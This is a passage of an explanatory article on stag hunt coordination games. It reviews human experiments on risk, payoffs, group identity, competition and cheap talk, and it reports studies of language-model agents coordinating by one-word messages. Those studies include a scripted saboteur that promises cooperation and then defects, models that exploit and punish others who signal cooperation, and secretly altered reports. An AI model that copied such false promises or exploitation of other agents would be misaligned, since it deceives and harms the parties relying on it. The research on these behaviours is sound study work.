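The experimenters can't tell from choices alone why somebody switched, so they could also ask each participant how likely it is that none, one, two or all three of the others will join, and pay for accurate answers. Near the switching point, someone who thinks as Güth supposed would give nearly all the probability to none or all three joining, while someone who thinks as in a global game would spread it evenly across the four possibilities. Heinemann and colleagues found weak evidence that people don't base their estimate on individual teammates. Beliefs about whether the group would succeed fitted the participants' choices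 better than beliefs about what each member would do.

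## What people do in stag hunt experiments

If people weigh the odds, fewer of them should make the coordinated move as p* rises, but if they simply go for the larger prize, nearly everyone should make it in every stag hunt. Economists began testing these predictions around 1990 by paying strangers to play such games without talking.

In an early experiment, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1990) had pairs play games in which one equilibrium was better for both players, and the pairs often settled on the worse one. In 1992 the same economists ran a stag hunt with a p* of 0.8, and most players chose the safe move when they could not send messages.

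Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the raw data from that stag hunt and seven later experiments, 970 participants in all. Players changed partners between rounds. Some experiments used the same game on a different scale, which leaves 14 distinct games:

| p* | Distinct games | Made the coordinated move in round 1 | In round 8 |
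|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2 | 90–91% | 96–100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.67–0.69 | 2 | 73–90% | 53–90% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 47–60% | 0–56% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 41–75% | 13–71% |
| 0.875 | 1 | 52% | 0% |

People respond to p*, and they respond more strongly with experience. In the first round, the share who joined was higher than p* in all five games with a p* below 0.7, so the coordinated move paid better on average. The share was lower than p* in all nine games with a p* of 0.75 or more, so the safe move paid better.

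But p* leaves much of the variation in joining rates unexplained. By round 8, the five games with a p* of 0.8 had joining rates from 13% to 71%. Even within one of these games, the share of players who joined in round 8 ranged from 13% to 88% across sessions of eight people.

### Games with the same p*

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three games that all have a p* of 0.8. On a scale where a joint success pays 45 and a lone attempt pays 0, the games are:

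| Safe move, if the other joins | Safe move, if the other plays safe | Gain from joining a joiner | Loss from joining alone | Joined in round 1 | In round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 53% | 31% |

(The rates for the first game include participants from a later experiment that used an equivalent game.)

The games differ in how many points a mistake loses. If the other player joins with probability p, the expected payoff of the coordinated move exceeds that of the safe move by (p − p*) times the sum of the gain and the loss. Battalio and his co-authors called that sum the optimization premium, and it is 15, 25 and 50 in the three games. Someone whose partner joins half the time loses an average of 4.5 points by attempting the coordinated move instead of the safe one in the first game, and 15 in the third.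 People have more reason to correct a mistake that loses more points, and they gave up on coordinating sooner in the third game.

People may also have joined less because there was less to win. Joint success is worth 33 points more than joint safety in the first game, 25 more in the second and only 5 more in the third.

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, points to two games that separate these explanations. Both have a p* of about 0.54 and the same optimization premium, so they offer the same gain from joining and the same loss from joining alone. They differ in how much better joint success is than joint safety. In the game with the larger difference, 81% of players joined in round 1 and 88% in round 75, compared with 64% and 50% in the other game. Harsanyi and Selten's axiom that only best replies matter implies that players should have treated the two games alike.

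Silva's own measure, relative salience, compares the attraction of the prize for coordinating with the attraction of the safe move's lower risk. When the payoffs are rescaled so that a = 1 and c = 0, the attraction of the prize is e / (e + e^d) and that of safety is e^d / (e^d + e^(1 − b)). If the first is larger, people should lean towards the coordinated move. In the original payoffs, this happens exactly when 2 × (a − d) is larger than b − c. The left side is twice what each player gains when both coordinate instead of both playing safe. The right side is the gap between the two players' payoffs when only one of them tries to coordinate.

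In the running example, where each player counts only their own points, the measure favors the strike until the safe objective is worth about 3.33 points (p* = 0.67). It favors the coordinated move in Battalio's first two games and the safe move in the third, which matches what most players had chosen by round 8. Across 33 games from 10 experiments, Silva found that it predicted choices better than risk dominance or the optimization premium.

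### Sixteen games on one screen

Most of the pooled experiments used games with a p* between 0.67 and 0.8, and only two of the 18 treatments made the coordinated move risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a wider range of p* values. In each of 15 rounds, students at Brown University had a new partner and chose a move in each of 16 stag hunts shown on one screen. Players always earned 90 if both made the coordinated move and 60 if both made the safe move, while the other two payoffs varied. The table shows the share of the 70 students in the main version who made the coordinated move in the last round, with p* in brackets.

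| Safe move, if the other joins | Lone attempt pays 40 | Pays 30 | Pays 20 | Pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97% (0.24) | 96% (0.32) | 91% (0.38) | 57% (0.43) |
| 45 | 96% (0.31) | 80% (0.40) | 40% (0.47) | 19% (0.53) |
| 65 | 84% (0.44) | 36% (0.55) | 20% (0.62) | 10% (0.67) |
| 85 | 50% (0.80) | 21% (0.86) | 11% (0.89) | 9% (0.91) |

Nearly everyone joined when p* was below 0.4, and few did when it was above 0.6. In between, small differences in p* mattered less than how much a player earned by joining alone. Three games had a p* between 0.43 and 0.47, and their joining rates were 84%, 57% and 40%. A player who joined alone earned 40 in the game with the 84% rate, and 10 or 20 in the other two.

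The smallest losses from failed coordination even led people to join when the safe move was better on average. Half the students joined in the game with a p* of 0.8. Against a partner who joins half the time, the coordinated move in that game averages 65 points and the safe move 72.5.

Silva's measure predicts play less well in these games. Since a pair always gains 30 points by coordinating, the measure favors the coordinated move whenever b − c is below 60, which is true of 14 of the 16 games. By the last round, a majority of players chose it in only seven. Silva also found that players settle on coordinating only when the balance strongly favors the prize.

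Dal Bó and colleagues also checked whether people play safe because they dislike risk. In a second version, points were the percentage chance of winning a fixed $35. A player who wants the best chance of the prize should then maximize average points, however much they dislike risk. Choices differed significantly between the two versions in three of the 16 games in the first round and in none by the last. Doubt about the partner is therefore a more likely reason for playing safe than a general dislike of risk.

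The number of games on the screen mattered more. When other students played only the game with a p* of 0.62 for all 15 rounds, the share who joined rose with experience to a high level, compared with 20% when the same game was one of 16. The difference may come from context, since a player who sees 16 games together may judge each one against the others. It seems less likely that a single game is just easier to think about, because people behaved much as they had with two moves when the researchers added three more to each single game.

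### Payoffs that change every round

Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) changed the payoffs slightly each round instead of repeating one game, and their participants coordinated unusually well. A follow-up experiment used this design to test the global-games argument. Groups of eight played 100 rounds. Joint success paid 500, a lone attempt paid 100, and the safe move paid an amount that changed every round. Each player's choice was matched with the choices of the seven others, and the player received the average payoff.

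In some groups everyone saw the exact safe payoff, and in others each player saw a private reading with a small error. With private readings, players should switch to the safe move when it pays more than 300, the payoff at which p* is one half.

Players mostly kept joining when the safe move paid well over 300, and behavior differed little between the version with private readings and the version with exact payoffs. Individual players' switching points ranged from 289 to 511 with private readings and from 344 to 504 with exact payoffs, excluding two players in the exact-payoff version who chose almost at random. In the last 25 rounds, everyone in one group joined whenever the safe move paid 486 or less, which corresponds to a p* of up to 0.97.

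How a group started seems to have mattered. In the groups with the lowest switching points, many members had begun by playing safe at fairly low payoffs, and the others lowered their switching points to match. More members of the other groups started out optimistic. The design may also have helped groups coordinate, since eight people who play each other 100 times have plenty of time to settle on a common rule. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people in general try for the larger prize, but it does show that a stable group can keep coordinating at a p* where strangers would give up.

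### Who the partner is

Imagawa et al. (2026) tested whether a partner's group affects people's choices. They recruited 287 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, had them choose between paintings and then told them that their taste placed them in the "Klee group". Each participant then played a stag hunt three times without learning any results, once with a partner from the same group, once with a partner from the "Kandinsky group" and once with a partner whose group was undisclosed. Joint success paid each player 200 yen, a lone attempt paid nothing and the safe move paid 100 yen, so p* was 0.5.

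When the partner was from their own group, 78% of participants joined, compared with 71% when the partner's group was undisclosed and 66% when the partner was from the other group. Their predictions of what the partner would do were almost the same, at 81%, 71% and 67%. Participants' measured generosity towards each kind of partner did not explain who joined. The group label seems to have worked by raising the estimate of p, as it should for a player who weighs the odds.

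Participants predicted their partner's move after making their own, so some may have given a prediction that justified their choice. They joined less often with a partner from the other group than with one whose group was undisclosed, but Imagawa et al. suspect this difference could be chance, because earlier research seldom found such an effect. Joining paid more on average with all three kinds of partner. Even with a partner from the other group, it averaged 132 yen, compared with a certain 100 yen for not joining.

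Children are more cautious. Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024), in *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*, report an experiment with 718 pupils aged 9 to 18 from seven schools in Tyrol, Austria. Each pupil chose once in a pair and once in a group of five, and the partners came from other schools. The safe move always paid 8 points. The published version of the study, with 727 pupils, gives these rates for pairs:

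| Joint success pays | Lone attempt pays | p* | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.875 | 18% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 13 | 1 | 0.58 | 52% |

The games rank by how often pupils joined in the order that p* predicts, but in every game too few pupils joined to make joining worthwhile. In the pooled experiments, adults joined far more often at similar values of p*, even in round 1. One reason may be that the adults knew more rounds would follow, while the pupils had a single try. Among the pupils, age made no consistent difference.

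In pairs, 46% of the pupils expected their partner to join, but only 31% joined. About 90% of those who expected the partner to play safe also played safe, while only 57% of those who expected the partner to join joined too. Playing safe while expecting the partner to join is not necessarily a mistake, because a pupil who thinks the partner is 60% likely to join would predict "join" but should still play safe in the first two games.

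In groups of five, where all five had to join, the rate fell from 31% to 12%. The adults in Heinemann and colleagues' study hardly adjusted to group size. The pupils may have adjusted because each of them faced both sizes, which made the difference hard to miss.

Being able to choose partners can matter more than knowing who they are. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021), in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, put 108 participants into groups of six for 30 rounds. Each player made one choice per round, which applied to every partner. The payoffs were 95 when both players joined, 5 for joining alone, 75 when both played safe and 90 for playing safe while the partner joined. That gives a p* of 0.93, so for a player with five partners, joining paid more than playing safe only if all five also joined.

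When everyone had to play with everyone, both players chose the coordinated move in 33% of pairings and both played safe in 54%. When players could refuse a partner, both chose the coordinated move in 72% of pairings, although the two versions had started out much alike. A pair that didn't play earned nothing, yet players who chose the coordinated move still refused 23% of the partners who had played safe the round before. The excluded players tended to switch to the coordinated move and rejoin the game. A captain who picks the squad can likewise leave out players who play safe.

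### When another group competes

In the experiments described so far, the choices of a pair or group affected only its own members. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, added a rival group to the minimum-effort game from the previous section. Two groups of seven students played ten rounds with the same payoffs, in points instead of cents. In the competitive version, the group with the higher minimum received these payoffs and the other group got nothing. If the groups tied, everyone got half their usual payoff.

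Average effort in the first round was about the same with and without a rival group, between 5.5 and 5.7. By the last round, it was 5.3 with a rival group and about 2.5 without one. Three of the 12 competing groups finished with every member choosing an effort of 7, and none of the 18 groups without competition did. Telling groups how the other group was doing, without making them compete for money, had no effect.

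Competition between groups lowers p*. For a student who considers only efforts 7 and 1, p* is 0.5 without competition, as before. If the rival group's lowest effort is 1, a student who chooses 1 can only tie, which pays 35 instead of 70. A student who chooses 7 gets 130 if the groupmates do the same and 5 if any of them chooses 1, so p* is 30 / (95 + 30) = 0.24. If the rival group's lowest effort is 4, a student who chooses 1 loses and gets nothing. Choosing 7 can't pay less than that, so p* is 0.

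Winner-take-all competition therefore removed the safe move. To test whether competition would help if the safe move remained, Bornstein and colleagues ran another version in which both groups kept their normal payoffs and each member of the winning group got a bonus of 100 points, or 50 in a tie. This lowers p* to between 0.27 and 0.35 against a rival whose lowest effort is 1, 4 or 7. Average effort over the ten rounds was 4.5, compared with 5.3 in the winner-take-all version and about 3.5 without competition. By the last round, the groups' lowest efforts, which determine the payoffs, were higher than without competition, but not significantly so.

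In the winner-take-all version, losing seems to have spurred groups to try harder. A group that had just lost raised its minimum 51% of the time, compared with 23% after a win. Students in a losing group got nothing however hard they tried, so they had little to lose by trying harder in the next round if the group was likely to lose again.

Better coordination did not raise the students' earnings. Under winner-take-all, only the winning group is paid, and in a tie each group receives half its payoffs. The average student could therefore earn at most 65 points a round, less than the 70 that any student could guarantee alone when there was no rival group. The extra effort would benefit someone who gains from both groups' output, such as an employer with two sales teams.

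In other contests, effort is wasted. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, had two groups compete for a prize. *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (2015), by the same researchers, gives the details. Each group had three members, and every member of the winning group got 60 francs, the experiment's currency. A group's chance of winning was the lowest effort by any of its members, divided by the sum of the two groups' lowest efforts. Players paid for their effort whether they won or lost.

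If everyone in both groups spends x, each player wins half the time and averages 30 − x. The two groups together would earn the most if everyone spent nothing and left the result to chance. But any common effort up to 15 is an equilibrium, and players in groups that could not talk spent about 8 each and averaged 22. If one group moved together from 8 to 14, its members would average about 24 and the other group's members about 14. A member who moved to 14 alone would drop to 16, so the move is worth the risk only if they are at least about 73% sure that both teammates will make it too.

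The experimenters then let the members of each group chat before choosing. The groups coordinated better, and effort rose to a little above 15, so average payoffs fell to about 15 or less. When only one group could chat, its members earned about as much as players did when nobody could, and the other group earned less. Almost every group still voted to open its chat when it had the choice. In the 2012 experiment, talk between the rival groups raised payoffs.

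Both experiments suggest that rivalry gives a group more reason to coordinate, and the second shows how two well-coordinated groups can end up worse off than two badly coordinated ones. Each group still has reason to coordinate well, because a group that stays at 8 while its opponent moves to 14 wins less often and earns less. The loss comes from both groups coordinating well, and neither can avoid it alone.

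### Choosing a move on this evidence

A player with an unknown partner can use the first-round results as a starting estimate of how likely the partner is to join. Strangers have usually joined often enough to make the coordinated move worthwhile when p* is below about 0.5, but usually not when it is above about 0.7. In the running example with a safe gain of 2, p* is 0.4 and a player should strike. With a safe gain of 3, p* is 0.6. At that level, strangers joined often enough in the pooled experiments, where people played one game at a time, but mostly did not on the screen with 16 games.

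After a few rounds, a partner's record is a better guide than these averages, because pairs and groups with identical payoffs ended up behaving so differently. The loss from failing alone also deserves more weight than p* gives it. Partners join more readily when a failed attempt still leaves them with something, so a team that wants to coordinate more could plan an easy retreat for a player whose teammates don't join.

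These numbers are hard to apply to a team. Most participants were anonymous strangers, and each was paid for their own points. Teammates who share one payoff have a lower p*, and a season together should make them more confident in each other, so they should join more often than these participants did. The amount of repetition also varied. In the pooled experiments, Dal Bó and colleagues found more coordination when the same two people could expect to meet more often, but those experiments differed in other ways too.

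Framing is harder to allow for. The Brown students saw moves labeled "1" and "2", which is very different from hearing a shouted call to attack. A painter's name alone changed the joining rate by 12 percentage points, and nobody knows what effect a team's colors, a captain or a crowd would have.

The stakes were also small. The Brown students earned about $34 for less than an hour, and the Japanese participants could win at most 200 yen on top of their fee. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves p* unchanged, but a player then loses ten times as much from each mistake. If Battalio and his co-authors are right about how the size of these losses affects play, players in a final should follow their beliefs more strictly than players in a laboratory, joining more often where p* is low and less often where it is high.

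## Whether talk makes the coordinated move safe

Most of the players in these experiments chose without communicating. Teammates can usually call out a plan before they act, and hearing "I'm going in" ought to help. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it doesn't change the payoffs or bind anyone. Cheap talk is useful to a player only if it moves their estimate of p, the chance that the teammate joins, across p*. Aumann's objection to promises, mentioned earlier, is that in some stag hunts they should not change this estimate at all.

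### Aumann's argument and the reply to it

Aumann made the argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using the 9, 8, 7, 0 game described earlier, where p* is 0.875. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) names the two hunters Artemis and Calliope. Suppose Artemis can speak before they choose.

1. If Artemis means to hunt stag, she gets 9 when Calliope does the same and 0 when she doesn't. She wants Calliope to hunt stag.
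2. If Artemis means to hunt hare, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope hunts hare too. She still wants Calliope to hunt stag.
3. So if the words "I'll hunt stag" make Calliope any more likely to hunt stag, Artemis will say them whatever she means to do.
4. Calliope can work this out. She would have heard the same promise either way, so she has no reason to change her estimate.

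If Calliope thought Artemis was 60% likely to hunt stag before hearing her promise, she should still think so afterwards, and 60% is too low for Calliope to hunt stag. A promise from Calliope in return should not change Artemis's estimate either.

The argument depends on step 2, which holds only when b is larger than d. In the running example it fails:

| Game | Safe player's payoff if the teammate joins | If the teammate plays safe | Gain from a false promise that works |
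|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's game | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Running example, own points | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Running example, shared payoff | 2 | 4 | −2 |

A teammate who counts only their own points has no motive either to lie or to be honest about striking. Under a shared payoff, a player who plans to play safe wants the other to play safe too, because a lone strike loses the team 2 points. Sharing the payoff therefore makes promises more believable, as well as lowering p*.

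Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that a believable statement of intent might have. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to eat together, has both properties. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither. The promise to hunt stag in Aumann's game is self-committing but not self-signaling.

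Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of Aumann's reasoning but still suspect that talk would do "a good deal" to help the hunters coordinate. One reason is that if Artemis expects Calliope to believe her promise to hunt stag, she gets 9 points by keeping it and only 8 by breaking it. She should break it only if she thinks Calliope is less than 87.5% likely to act on it. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. He found Aumann's argument compelling if Artemis picks her move first and then decides what to say. If she speaks first and chooses afterwards, she may persuade herself as well as Calliope to hunt stag.

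Theory can't settle whether talk makes the coordinated move safe, because ignoring all talk is always consistent with rational play. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium and think it unrealistic. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message.

### Promises between people

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested both orders with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player marked A or B on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play". The payoffs followed Aumann's pattern (a = 90, b = 80, d = 70), and c was 50, 10 or 0 in different groups, so p* ranged from 0.67 to 0.875.

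When the sender wrote the message first and chose afterwards, 95% of senders promised the coordinated move, and both players made it in 86% of pairings. Without messages, both players made the coordinated move in 16% of pairings. In the riskiest version, with c = 0, senders kept 79 of their 89 promises, or 88.8%. That is barely above the 87.5% at which the coordinated move earns a listener as much on average as the safe one.

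When senders had to choose their move before writing, both players coordinated in only 38% of pairings, and 63 of the senders' 147 promises contradicted the move they had already made. Of the six groups of six players, two coordinated almost entirely, two soon played safe almost entirely, and two stayed mixed. On the strictest statistical test, Charness could not distinguish these results from play without messages. The payoffs are the same whether senders choose or write first, so Farrell's point was about psychology, and the results supported it.

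Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got a result much closer to Aumann's prediction. At the University of Manchester, paired players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer and then chose. In one game the safe move always paid 800, so nobody had a reason to mislead. Both players promised the coordinated move 148 times, and both kept the promise 137 times. In the other game the safe move paid 900 if the partner coordinated and 700 if not. Both players promised the coordinated move 130 times, but both kept the promise only 32 times. Players were almost equally likely to make the promise in both games.

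The table shows how often both players coordinated, in these experiments and in the 1992 stag hunt by Cooper and co-authors. In every case the players spoke before choosing.

| Payoffs (a, b, d, c) | Experiment | No messages | One player speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 800, 800, 0 | Cooper and co-authors, last 11 rounds | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| 1000, 800, 800, 0 | Clark and colleagues | 2% | – | 70% |
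| 1000, 800, 800, 0 | Charness | – | 72% | – |
| 1000, 900, 700, 0 | Clark and colleagues | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| 1000, 900, 700, 0 | Charness | – | 84% | – |

The last two rows use the same payoffs but have very different results. Charness's players wrote by hand, only one player in each pair sent a message, and they were students in a different country. Any of these differences might explain the gap. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran in the same way, senders promised to cooperate 71 times and did so 7 times, so handwriting alone does not make people honest. Letting both players send messages might reduce coordination when promises are doubtful, since each player must then guess whether the other believed their promise. It clearly helps when nobody has a reason to lie, as the first row shows.

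In a third game from Clark and colleagues, the safe move paid 900 points if the partner also played safe but only 700 if the partner coordinated, so a player who planned to play safe would lose points by misleading the partner into coordinating. Players mostly used the messages honestly, but about half of them announced the safe move, and the pairs mostly settled on it. The 1,000 points for coordinating were not enough to draw them away from the safer 900. Honest talk lets a team agree, but the team may agree on the safe move.

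Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared the effect of receiving a message from the partner with that of seeing the partner's previous move against somebody else. In their stag hunt (a = 70, b = d = 55, c = 10, so p* is 0.75), the two players chose the same move 51% of the time with neither, 67% when one saw the other's previous move, and 84% when one received a message. In a prisoner's dilemma, where promises should be worthless, both raised cooperation equally, from 22% to 40%. In a game of chicken, seeing the previous move raised cooperation slightly more than a message did. A player who receives a message learns what the partner plans to do now, which is more useful than knowing last round's choice if the partner has no reason to lie.

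### When a message can get lost

Honest teammates can still fail to coordinate if their messages sometimes don't arrive. In the coordinated-attack problem, two generals on opposite hills can win only by attacking together, and the enemy may catch any messenger they send. The first general sends a time for the attack but can't be sure the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but can't be sure it arrived either, and so on.

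*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) turned this into a game in which only one of two players learns which coordination game they are playing. The same reasoning applies to the running example, where the safe objective is worth 3. Suppose the strong target is open half the time and guarded half the time, and only one teammate, the scout, can see which. Two players who strike an open target together get 5 each, and any other strike earns nothing. When the target is open, the scout's radio sends a signal, the partner's radio automatically confirms it, the scout's radio confirms the confirmation, and so on until a signal gets lost. Each signal has a 5% chance of getting lost.

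1. A partner whose radio has received nothing thinks the target is probably guarded. There is only about a 5% chance that it is open and the first signal got lost, so the partner plays safe.
2. A scout who sees an open target but gets no confirmation knows that either the first signal or the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because the confirmation could get lost only if the first signal arrived. The chance that the partner heard anything is therefore about 49%. A strike averages at most 2.4 points, and the safe objective is worth 3, so the scout plays safe.
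3. A partner who heard the first signal, and whose own confirmation got no answer, is in the same position as the scout in step 2. The scout probably never got the confirmation and will play safe, so the partner does too.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of signals.

Twenty confirmations leave the pair no better off than none. Both players know that the target is open, both know that the other knows, and so on many times over, but they still lack common knowledge. Each player's doubt about the last signal makes it unsafe to act on the one before, and so on back to the first. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic message timing and to groups of more than two whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

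Whether unreliable messages block the coordinated move depends on the threshold p*. If the safe objective is worth 2, p* is 0.4, so the scout's 49% is high enough to strike without a confirmation, and the partner can then strike on the first signal. Unreliable messages therefore block only coordinated moves with a p* of about one half or more, the same boundary that van Damme and Carlsson found when players see the payoffs with small errors.

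The chain of confirmations prevents the joint strike. Suppose the scout's radio sends one signal and the partner's radio sends no confirmations. The scout is then 95% sure that the partner heard it, a strike averages 4.75 points, and the pair can strike together even with a safe gain of 3. When a player expects a confirmation, its absence gives that player reason to doubt that the last message arrived. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* similarly finds that players can choose the riskier and more rewarding move if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough.

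People seldom reason through so many steps, so a real pair with a good radio would probably strike after a confirmation or two. A team that wants to be careful can agree on one clear call and on what silence means. (If the opponent can overhear the call, the team also needs to keep its meaning secret, as with the hidden signals described earlier.)

### One-word messages between language models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) play the four-player 10/3/0 game from the section on team size, in which the stag needs all four hunters. Without messages, none hunted stag. When each could first broadcast a single word, 96.7% of their choices were stag. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, messages raised the rate from 52% to 100%.

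The models mostly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words like "together" worked less well, probably because they don't name a move. A team's call should name the move for the same reason.

All four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which may coordinate without messages or may be better at lying. The game also made it easy for talk to work, because the safe payoff is fixed and no model could gain by luring the others into the stag hunt.

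In a harder case from the same work, models contributed to a common pot and could then pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what the models had, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens because other models exploited and punished those that signaled cooperation. When each contributed token returned its full value to the contributor, messages led to full cooperation and slightly higher earnings.

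### A saboteur in the team

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) added a saboteur to the same four-player game, meaning a player that promises the coordinated move and then does something else. The saboteur was a fixed script that replaced one model and broadcast "stag" in every round but hunted hare. Each group played five rounds and could see everything that had happened so far. In 20 games without a saboteur, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With one, this was impossible because the script never hunted stag.

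The honest players' choices are more informative:

| Share of honest players hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One saboteur | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two saboteurs | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One saboteur who betrays half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Nearly all the honest players showed trust in the first round. More than half abandoned the hunt after a single betrayal, while the rest kept trying. In every game in the main group, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare permanently after the first betrayal. Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games, and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral explained in round 2 that the saboteur had said "stag" before but hunted hare. In round 5 of one game, after four failures, Qwen still took the repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing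 trust.

The expected payoffs favor Mixtral's argument. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if there is at least a 30% chance that all three other players will join. After one broken promise, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the saboteur joins next time at one third, so trying again is worth at most 3.3 points, even if the other two are certain to join. After two broken promises, it is worth at most 2.5 points, less than the 3 for a hare. The models that gave up on stag averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that kept trying averaged 0.45.

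The occasional traitor was harder to deal with. If the three honest players had all kept hunting stag, they would have succeeded half the time and averaged 5 points each. If they had all hunted hare, they would have averaged 3. Instead they split between stag and hare and averaged 2.37, while the saboteur averaged 2.64.

El Mir and colleagues replaced some of the models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and repeated the tests. In groups of four, both gave up after a betrayal in every game, and GPT-4o often played safe from the first round. In groups of five and six, GPT-4o gave up in fewer than half of the games. How a model family behaves may therefore depend partly on who else is playing. El Mir and colleagues worry that training models to cooperate makes them easy to exploit, but they can't separate the effect of training from differences in size and design.

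The honest players could identify the saboteur after one round, but under the rules they could neither replace it nor catch the stag without it. If any three of the four players had been enough to catch the stag, they could have ignored the saboteur. A spare member therefore protects a team against sabotage as well as lateness.

### Hidden and altered messages

El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages each model could see, with no saboteur present. In the "ring", each player saw the words of two neighbours. In the "star", a central player saw every word and the others saw only the central player's. In half of the games the prompts explained the restriction, and in the other half the messages were simply missing. All four players hunted stag in this share of rounds:

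| | All messages visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes what each player can see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompt does not mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Models that saw the same few messages without knowing that others were hidden coordinated well, so missing information can't explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that models aware of the restriction began to worry about what the unseen players intended. That would fit the electronic mail game, where coordination fails because a player doubts what the other has heard.

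Some of the collapse in the ring and the star may come from the wording of the prompts, though. The prompts that described the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players. In the first column of the table, no message was hidden in either version, yet the rate of full coordination still differed by 30 percentage points.

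*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied altered reports with newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each group consisted of copies of one model, which chose in turn after seeing the earlier players' reports. The experimenters secretly reversed some players' choices, so that "stag" became "hare" in the public record, and had the model write a reason for the reversed choice. The reversed choices also counted in the game.

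In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the share of successful hunts fell from 97% when the experimenters reversed one player's choice to 12% when they reversed four. Based on the models' original choices, the share fell only to 78%. Most of the drop therefore came directly from the reversals, since reversing four of five stag choices leaves one stag hunter. The models did respond to the reports they saw. A model was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all earlier reports were of stag than when none were. In 83% of cases, the choices matched a simple rule that estimates p from the share of stag reports and compares it with the break-even value.

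However, this study can't show how well models cope with lies. An altered report still matched the move that counted, so a model that believed it made no mistake about the outcome. A team with a liar in it would face false reports while the moves went ahead as chosen, and Liu and colleagues point out that they had no such condition.

### How far a promise should move the estimate

Suppose that before any talk a player thinks the teammate will join with probability q. Teammates who mean to join always promise to. Those who don't mean to join make the same promise with probability f. After hearing the promise, the player should estimate the chance of joining as

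p = q / (q + (1 − q) × f)

If every non-joiner makes the promise, f is 1 and p is still q, which is Aumann's case. If no non-joiner does, p is 1. Starting from q = 0.5:

| Share of non-joiners who promise anyway (f) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the promise (p) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 1 |

In the running example with a safe gain of 3, where p* is 0.6, a promise to join is enough to justify the coordinated move if at most two thirds of players who won't join would promise to anyway. In Aumann's game, the limit is one in seven.

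In Charness's data, 85 of the 180 senders who had to choose a move before sending a message chose to coordinate, and 84 of them said so. Of the 95 who chose the safe move, 63 also promised to coordinate. By the formula, a promise raised the chance that the sender had chosen to coordinate from 47% to 57%, well short of the 86% needed in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance was 10% both before and after the promise.

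The formula covers only the information a promise reveals. When senders spoke before choosing their moves, promises also changed what they did, which is why 89% of them kept their word in the riskiest game, where only 29% of players coordinated without messages.

The value of f depends mostly on how much the sender would lose by making a false promise, so a message should change the estimate of p only in proportion to that loss. If the sender would lose nothing or would gain by lying, a cautious player should keep the earlier estimate. People lie less than this rule assumes, since a third of Charness's players who chose the safe move told the truth when lying would have benefited them.

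A false promise can hurt the player who makes it within the game, as it does when teammates share a payoff, or outside it. A regular partner who breaks a promise loses the benefit of the next one, and a captain can drop a player who does it twice. A stranger in a one-off match risks neither. Skyrms's book *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* discusses signals that are too hard to fake, and its chapter on cheap talk gives the example of an antelope's high leap, which is a reliable sign of speed. A teammate who has already left the safe objective and is running towards the target has given up something a liar would want to keep, so this should raise a player's estimate that the teammate will join the coordinated move more than any call would.

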